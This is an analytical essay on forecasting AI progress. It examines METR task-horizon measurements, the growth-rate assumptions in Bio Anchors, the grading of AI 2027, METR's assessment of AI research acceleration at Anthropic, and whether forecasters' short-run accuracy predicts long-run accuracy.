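The comparison between versions was part of a wider audit. Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to see whether the records could support a forecast of capability from training computation. Only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR task horizon. The computation estimate was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. None of the 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, had a METR task horizon in the audit.

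This is a problem for models that predict the task horizon from computation, as the AI Futures Model does. Outsiders can't check that relationship on the newest leading systems. The seven systems with figures for both are an odd sample, because their inclusion depends on what companies disclosed and when. Developers have fuller records, so they may be able to run checks that outsiders can't.

METR's measurements also made up 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally represented sources. The share is this high partly because Costa chose systems for an audit meant to connect computation with METR's measure, and it does not describe AI evaluation as a whole. Still, all 52 measurements depend on the same collection of tasks and the same human times, so an error in either would affect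 many of them at once.

### Equal multiples and unequal steps

Even with a fixed set of tasks, a doubling at one point on the scale may not represent the same improvement as a doubling elsewhere. The flat stretch that Fithian and Drew Nguyen found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time is an example. Their flexible curve for difficulty predicted success on held-out tasks better, on average, than a straight line did, by all 12 of the measures they used.

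Outside that stretch, the curve is close to straight. Raising the task horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both versions of GPT-4 in Costa's comparison probably lie in the flat stretch. The time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty there, so the two models' task horizons may depend unusually heavily on which tasks METR chose.

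The flat stretch is a reason for caution about the tasks METR adds next, though not about its recent values, because the two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason in advance why longer tasks should stay on the straight line. If they don't, a forecaster could be exactly right about the rate of improvement and still get the date wrong. At four months per doubling, going from a work week of 40 hours to a month of 167 hours takes about eight months. If difficulty rose half as fast over that range, systems improving at the same rate would take about four months, and if it rose twice as fast, they would take about 16.

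One way around this is to extrapolate the ability score that the model gives each AI system, instead of human time. Fithian and Nguyen's ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's published task horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected task horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures human time. But an ability score has no natural unit, and nobody could say which score corresponds to a month of work without using human time again.

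### Does an Automated Coder have a task horizon?

Even if METR could measure task horizons of any length, a forecaster would still need to know what length is enough for an Automated Coder, if any finite length is.

METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly self-contained work that a program can score. In its January note, METR calls it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of a task horizon of months or years, partly because most months-long human work involves collaboration. None of its tasks at the time involved interacting with a person. METR therefore sees no right answer to whether a system with a three-year task horizon could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. An AI system might complete very long tasks of this kind and still be unable to replace a team of engineers.

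High reliability is also hard to measure. METR says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% task horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. Two systems with the same 50% task horizon could differ greatly at 99%, and the current tasks would not show the difference.

The required task horizon could also be short. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. A company that learned to divide its software into small pieces might be able to dismiss its engineers while its AI systems still had short task horizons. The threshold would then depend on how the company organises its work, and two companies using the same AI system could cross it years apart.

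METR thinks there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite task horizon. But that argument applies to a system that can do everything people can, while an Automated Coder only has to be worth more to a company than its programmers. An Automated Coder could well arrive at a finite task horizon, and nobody can say beforehand how long that horizon would be.

Data from real work suggest how far the two scales may differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal findings with task horizons inferred from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the inferred values were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the factor stayed at 33, which is about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmark by about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam also finds that the gap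 grew between June and October, and if it keeps growing, the lag would lengthen too. The size of the factor is doubtful because the inferred values are not METR's own measurements and the companies may time their tasks differently. The change in the gap is more useful to a forecaster, if each company measured the same way throughout.

The AI Futures Project has tried to avoid the problem by using other measures. Besides the speed-up of software engineers, it now extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three methods predict similar dates for an Automated Coder, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method only sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs and the rest of the model is the same. The same three people also chose many of the inputs.

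The speed-up does have a finite target, Kokotajlo's 20 or the 32 of the full model's median case, but it is hard to measure. The low figure of 1.04 came from METR's experiment with software developers. METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and it redesigned the study in February. In May, it also distinguished between the speed-up on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, which can differ substantially once people use AI to take on different tasks. A speed-up of 20 on the work engineers did in 2024 might mean little by the time anyone measures it.

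METR has also studied the speed-up of AI research from inside a company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A later team could repeat the assessment only if Anthropic granted it similar access.

### What it would take to extend the measure

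A series of measurements can outlast any one set of tasks if testers link each version to the next. Exam designers do this by giving both versions of a test to some people, or by putting some of the same questions in both. AI testers can run some systems on both versions, or put some of the same tasks in both.

Shared systems have to remain available, and by January companies had withdrawn some of METR's older ones. Open-weight models don't have this problem, and Costa recommends a fixed panel of them for testers to rerun on every version. METR could start one with models it has already measured. Its 2025 update log includes DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. However, Costa's audit used values from the newer version and has no METR value for any open-weight system. The panel would need about 31 systems to detect a slope of 1.1, or fewer if testers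 chose them to cover the whole range of scores. An undetected slope of 1.1 would put a forecast off by a factor of four over 20 doublings.

Shared tasks are easier to keep. According to METR's figures, 102 of the original 170 tasks went into the January version unchanged. But a task links two versions only while some AI systems succeed at it and others fail. Longer tasks therefore have to be ready before the leading systems reach the limit of what the old tasks can measure, and in spring 2026 the longer tasks weren't ready.

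They are also expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. At an assumed $100 an hour, four attempts at a 167-hour task would cost about $67,000, and 30 such tasks would cost $2 million. Each attempt would also take a month of full-time work, while the leading task horizon doubles in less than four months.

Each link to a new version adds some error. Costa's interval extends about 15% on either side of the estimated slope. If a forecaster chained four links of that precision, with independent errors, the combined slope would be uncertain by about 30% either way. At METR's recent pace of a new version every ten months, a ten-year forecast would need about a dozen links.

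A second team with its own tasks and its own human times would provide a check that linking can't. Its task horizons could differ from METR's, since METR itself found values 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software, but the ratio between the two series should stay constant. If the ratio starts to drift, the forecaster knows that the two series no longer measure the same thing, and a third series could help show which one had changed. However, if all three teams used only tasks that a computer can score, their series could agree and still overstate progress on work that requires judgment.

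## Can the parts of a forecast be checked when its conclusion cannot?

A forecast of automated research usually follows from smaller claims, many of which can be checked years earlier. For example, someone who derives a date from the growth of computing power also predicts next year's computing power. A tester can therefore split the forecast into inputs, intermediate steps and a conclusion, score the claims whose outcomes are known, replace any inputs that were wrong, and run the model again.

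Suppose a forecaster claims in 2020 that a certain future machine needs a million times as much computation as the largest existing one, and that the largest will grow tenfold every two years. Six tenfold steps take 12 years, so the forecast is 2032. By 2024 the largest machine should have grown a hundredfold, but it has grown 10,000-fold, or tenfold every year. With the corrected rate, the forecast becomes 2026. This comparison tests the growth rate but provides very little evidence about whether the machine needs a million times as much computation. The true figure must be more than 10,000, or the machine would already exist, but a billion would fit the evidence equally well and put the date at 2029.

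### The growth rates in Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report has nearly this structure. GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Cotra combined the requirements from her brain and evolution yardsticks in a weighted average, then estimated how fast effective compute would grow. Tom Davidson, who built a related model in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines effective compute for the largest training run as

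effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

Researchers can estimate the growth of each factor from past data, so a tester can check each one. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the assumptions in both models with what happened. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's estimates for 2020 to 2025.

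| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson assumed | Epoch AI later estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is calculated from the two figures below it. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out the length of training runs. Their largest error was on algorithms, which accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

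Cotra had said that she had thought about this part least and had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation each of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. Cotra assumed slower progress, partly because nobody could optimise directly for a transformative system that did not yet exist.

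Without that adjustment, her effective compute would have grown about 4.7 times a year, still less than half the later estimate. Most of the error came from the choice of task. Later research found that algorithms seem to improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. A walk-forward test on Hernandez and Brown's data could not have revealed this, because the AlexNet trend could have continued unchanged while the leading language models improved much faster.

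Someone tracking algorithmic progress could have found the error early. Astral Codex Ten credits Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research with correctly guessing, with only two more years of data than Cotra had, that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that she had entered the main growth rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the final distribution too narrow. That distribution gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median forecast of 2026.

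### How much computation the milestone needs

The retrospective reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030, instead of 2043, when it uses Epoch AI's figures. But Crox's recalculation changed the amount of computation needed for full automation as well as correcting the measured inputs. He also started from a version of the model that gave about 2040, and his growth figures were slightly different, at about 2.5 times a year in the original and 12 times in the update.

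| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date is Crox's average across scenarios that range from 2026 to 2035. The measured growth rates alone move the date five or six years earlier, and the lower requirement moves it eight years earlier.

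No one has measured the requirement. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he acknowledges that this figure is hard to ground in data. He then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, an estimate based partly on how animal behaviour changes with brain size. Together, these two figures cut the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000. The corrected date therefore depends at least as much on a new judgment as on the corrected record. Astral Codex Ten describes the match between 2030 and current opinion as reassuring, but the match adds little evidence because the people who hold that opinion have watched the same growth in computation.

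A calculation shows how much the requirement matters. The retrospective puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about 12 orders of magnitude. If growth is constant, the number of years needed is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 | 7.8 |
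| 12 | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

An error of four orders of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by about seven years at the slower growth rate, but by less than four at the faster one. Correcting the growth rate has therefore made the unknown requirement less important, as long as the growth lasts, which it may not. In Davidson's original settings, growth in physical computation falls to about 25% a year after 2029, because companies cannot keep devoting a larger share of the world's chips to training.

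The record sets a lower limit on the requirement. At Epoch AI's rate, effective compute has grown by about six orders of magnitude since GPT-3, to roughly 10²⁹ operations. Transformative AI has not arrived, which rules out Cotra's lowest guesses, and each further year without it at that rate rules out about one more order of magnitude. The retrospective makes a similar point with METR's data. Planning only seconds ahead is evidently not enough for AGI, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But no observation can set an upper limit until the milestone is reached.

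Cotra's weighted average offers little protection against this uncertainty. According to the retrospective, her highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, based on a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the result. The forecast therefore does not depend on the exact weights, but it would still be wrong if the comparison between brains and AI training were misleading.

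### The grading of *AI 2027*

Because a scenario has no equations to rerun, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked *AI 2027* in February 2026 by comparing its dates with actual progress in 2025. They express each comparison as a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it was half as fast, and they used the ratio to lengthen the rest of the timetable. For example, in the scenario a company is valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October, which took six months. From the dates alone, the multiplier is two months divided by six, or about a third.

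| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Computation | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | Rising | Behind |

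The 80% task horizon, which the table leaves out, was either on pace or well behind, depending on the curve used for comparison. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on pace. For instance, companies advertised agents as personal assistants but struggled to attract users. However, the leading American company was up to two months ahead in the race, rather than the predicted three to nine.

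Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81%. AI's speed-up of research fell behind the scenario's prediction mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. This result is harder to interpret because both the prediction and the outcome were their own estimates, so it reflects a change of mind more than a measured miss.

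#### From many scores to one

Lifland and Kokotajlo got their overall figure of about 65% by averaging within categories and then across them, which gives 58% to 66% depending on whether they use means or medians. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions are about computation, which they consider less informative than direct signs of capability.

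The choice of weights is reasonable, but it has a large effect. If progress from April 2025 runs at 58% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2029, while at 84% it arrives in mid-2028. Publishing the weights along with the scenario would have prevented any suspicion that the results had influenced them.

A single average also hides the most useful pattern. If the seven predictions about computation had averaged exactly 100%, the other eight would have had to average about 53% to give the overall mean of 75%. The companies would then have bought the expected computation and got about half the expected progress from it. Anyone revising the model would need to fix the link from computation to capability.

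Lifland and Kokotajlo also corrected for the slower growth in computing power and staff that they expect later. This put the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about a year later than stretching the timetable alone would put it. In July 2026, they added a preliminary update that put the multiplier at about 75% on newer data. With that multiplier, stretching the timetable alone puts the rise earlier, between about August 2027 and late 2028.

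Both calculations treat the multiplier as a constant. Progress in the scenario keeps speeding up, so real progress at 65% of the scenario's pace in the first year is weak evidence of the pace in the third. A world that follows the same curve but starts six months late would have a low multiplier at first and a much higher one later.

#### The curve that readers saw

Without a fixed forecast to score, the result can depend heavily on which version is used, as the task horizon shows. The 80% task horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve on the faulty graph published with *AI 2027*. It grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the April 2025 model, one of the paths that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027.

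The first figure tests the forecast that people read and shared in April 2025, so anyone scoring *AI 2027* as a public forecast should use it. The second tests the model, so it is the one to use for improving the model. If the task horizon counts as one of the 15 predictions, switching curves changes their plain mean by only about 2.5 percentage points. The choice of curve matters far more to anyone who regards the task horizon as the best single indicator.

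Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures, put all the predictions and outcomes in a public spreadsheet, and published an overall result that made their scenario look too fast. None of this suggests that they graded themselves generously. The greater difficulty in grading one's own forecast is making many small decisions about what a sentence meant, which benchmark result counts, and which predictions were too easy to deserve credit. They noted, for example, that one of their descriptions was already true when they published it. An outside grader could use the same spreadsheet to make those decisions without knowing which answer suited the forecasters.

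### METR's estimate of AI's contribution to AI progress

The most important part of *AI 2027* is the claim that AI will speed up AI research enough to bring superintelligence soon after automated coding. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had only indirect evidence about it. METR's experiment with software developers, revised in February (METR, 2026), gave an unreliable signal, partly because some participants ran several AI agents at once and the time they spent on each task was hard to measure. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code was as good as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his METR colleagues disagreed.

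These studies were about the work that goes into research. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, also covered how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use.

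METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgment is that the pace on well-specified tasks has about doubled, which is also based on the rest of what the team saw.

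Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The choice of estimate affects how surprising the result is. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the lower estimate would barely have surprised him. With the main estimate, AI's contribution is a speed-up of 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues calculate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that had looked too fast in February.

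The main estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that argument hard to maintain, but outsiders cannot run those models to confirm the scores.

#### From overall progress to researchers' work

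An overall speed-up of 1.7 implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Effective compute grows through better algorithms and through more computation, and AI research mainly improves the algorithms. If algorithms supply a share *s* of normal growth and computation keeps its old pace, then progress at *r* times the normal rate requires algorithms to improve

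1 + (*r* − 1)/*s*

times as fast as before. Epoch AI's figures in the Bio Anchors comparison give an *s* of about 0.46. Cotra also assumes that researchers' labour and computation for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Increase in effective labour |
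|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2.5 | 4.2 | 18 |

The rows cover METR's range after attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. Cotra estimates four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier discoveries. She notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The fit only weakly supports either number, since METR's range is compatible with almost any reported speed-up between 2 and 18 times.

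#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not public. METR reports that the company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR did say it was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

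The evidence for METR's guess of 80% is the most heavily redacted. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version, notes that the public version omits the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Readers can therefore examine the argument that progress has sped up, but not the argument that AI is the cause.

There are some reasons to trust METR's word. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

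Even with full access, experts can disagree about whether an intermediate step has occurred. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. The company said in its filing to go public that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra concludes from METR's report that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

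### How far a confirmed part can carry the conclusion

Suppose a forecast will come true for the reasons given only if its inputs and one untested link are both right. If a reader gives the inputs a 50% chance of being right and the link, independently, a 30% chance, the whole argument has a 15% chance. Checking the inputs can raise that to 30% at most, if they all prove correct, or lower it to zero if an essential one proves wrong.

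The predicted event may still happen on time by another route, or because two errors cancel out. In the simple calculation for Bio Anchors, growth of 3.6 times a year covers 12 orders of magnitude in 21.6 years. Someone who accepted the faster growth but kept that date would have to argue that AGI needs 22 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, rather than 12. That is possible, but it is a new claim, and the failed input counts against the old date until someone supplies evidence for it.

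For *AI 2027*, METR's estimate supports the claim that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but whether that speedup will compound is untested. Cotra explains that even holding progress at its new pace requires AI to contribute more and more, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner while the human workforce grows no faster. Her extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on the speedup compounding. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent compounding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

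The link could fail even if every part scored so far stays correct. For example, AI might multiply researchers' work by 10 this year and by 20 next year, but AECI's growth could still fall back towards its old rate if each discovery became that much harder to make.

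## Does accuracy in the short run earn trust in the long run?

When a long-range forecast can't yet be checked, readers can still check the forecaster's record on shorter-term predictions. Someone who predicts full automation of AI research by 2035 has often also predicted next year's benchmark scores, which can be checked much sooner. The argument for relying on this record is that good forecasting is a general skill, so people who notice trends, state honest probabilities and revise them when the facts change should do better than others at any lead time.

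This assumes that the same skill governs both lead times, and a simple formula shows how much depends on that. If a forecaster's short-run score is *z* standard deviations above average, their expected advantage in the long run is about

*r* × ρ × *z*

standard deviations, where *r* is the correlation between scores and true short-run skill, and ρ is the correlation between short-run and long-run skill. With an *r* of 0.7 and a ρ of 0.5, a forecaster who scores two standard deviations above average has an expected long-run advantage of 0.7. Scoring more short-run questions brings *r* closer to 1 but does nothing to ρ. Only long-range forecasts that have resolved can reveal ρ.

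For AI, ρ could well be low. Predicting a benchmark a year ahead mostly means extending a trend, whereas predicting automated research requires judging how strong the feedback will be and what level of capability is enough. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a similar difficulty with forecasts of human extinction, where feedback is slow and there are only "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

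### The tournament on existential risk

The most direct evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some questions were due to resolve within a few years, and others concerned risks as far ahead as 2100. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

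By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants gave roughly the same estimates of the danger from AI as the least accurate.

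That makes the short-run record useless for choosing between these particular estimates, but it doesn't show that skill fails to carry over to long-run forecasts. Suppose the true risk is 3% and skill carries over perfectly. Accurate forecasters would then give estimates near 3%. If inaccurate forecasters' estimates scattered evenly above and below 3%, accuracy and risk estimates would still have a correlation of zero.

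The test could also have missed a real relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If scores on the 38 questions correlated only 0.5 with true skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.15. The participants were also unusually able. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, and correlations tend to shrink when a study covers only one end of the range of ability.

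Another result is stronger evidence against the proxy. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. If extending the trend does as well as the experts on the short-run questions, a good score on them is poor evidence of insight into the next 75 years.

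### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest surveyed a different group about the coming year. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
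| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This record is good on benchmarks but poor on revenue and public opinion. Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. Three of those questions have resolved, all as yes, with median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65%. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three questions are a very small sample, but they suggest that skill at predicting benchmarks may not carry over even to other questions about the same year.

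Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those with later dates, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI explains why even a much longer list of benchmarks might not separate them. Some people expect AI to take decades because they think benchmarks will rise slowly, while others expect benchmarks to rise fast but doubt that high scores mean much. Epoch AI considers this doubt a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Two such people could make identical benchmark forecasts for years and still disagree by decades about when automation will arrive.

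Forecasts for 2026 and beyond have mostly been too low. In LEAP's survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was too low, but the score is a coarse measure. A commenter on the post pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The commenter added that earlier models together solved three, though none solved more than one.

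Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events that company leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32%, but AI had already reached 40% a year earlier.

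Cotra came third of the 421 in the AI Digest survey, but her strong record did not prevent errors in her forecasts for 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) gives her January forecast of the 50% task horizon at the end of the year as a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November measurement, on its revised tasks, was about 40 hours. That is roughly the 80th percentile of her January forecast, so the original miss was an ordinary one. Her revised guess now looks like the larger error, unless a much stronger model arrives in December or METR's tasks understate what the models can do.

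Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated during 2026, and kept that figure in February. If the year ends without it, this forecast adds only 0.01 to her Brier score, which hardly distinguishes her from someone who said 1%. Her score would then depend mainly on her benchmark forecasts and very little on the question that matters most.

### One trend break and many misses

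A list of forecasts that were all too low is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks if the misses shared a cause. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists gave these probabilities to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
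| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have got all four wrong. Counted as a single event, they favour the specialists' view of AI progress by only between two to one and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to one.

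The difference is large enough to matter in the argument about long-run risk. A later Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people brought together a group who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a group who put it at 0.12%. Moving from the lower figure to the higher takes evidence of about 208 to one. On a logarithmic scale, evidence of 65 to one would cover most of that distance, and evidence of three to one would cover about a fifth. Both comparisons assume that benchmark scores bear directly on the risk of catastrophe, which is disputed.

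Todd says his more recent misses share a cause. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and several of his forecasts were too low. If ten forecasts each had an independent even chance of being too low, all ten would be too low about once in 1,000 times. But if all ten rested on one judgment about whether the new pace would last, they would all be too low half the time, and adding another 20 benchmarks would barely change that.

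The same misses also appear in more than one review. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and takes many of his comparisons from it, so his article and the institute's posts partly describe the same forecasts.

Results that depend on something other than the pace of model improvement are more informative. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern threefold. Forecasters therefore underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue without underrating AI in general, since they did better on, or overestimated, several of its wider effects.

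### Picking winners after a fast run

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the LEAP panelists who were most accurate on questions such as the one about LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. However, after a period of unexpectedly fast progress, the most accurate forecasters will tend to be those who always expect fast progress.

Suppose 1,000 forecasters have no skill. Each guesses how fast AI will improve, and their guesses are spread evenly from 0.5 to 2 times the old pace. The actual pace turns out to be 1.9. The best tenth guessed between about 1.83 and 1.98, and they look excellent. If the pace stays at 1.9 the next year, they win again, still without any skill. If it falls back to 1, they miss by about 0.9, while the group's average guess, 1.25, misses by only 0.25.

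Specialists in the tournament expected more technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on two climate questions. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 from superforecasters, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, specialists forecast 0.60 million tonnes and superforecasters 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups had almost the same accuracy, but specialists would have looked better if only the AI questions had been scored, and superforecasters if only these climate questions had.

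A whole survey can also have a good record by luck. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found that their median dates were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and that only one result fell outside their 90% range. When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 with the same wording, nine milestones had arrived, or soon would, before the median date, and none had arrived late. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Respondents had expected five of them to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT achieved those five three months after the survey.

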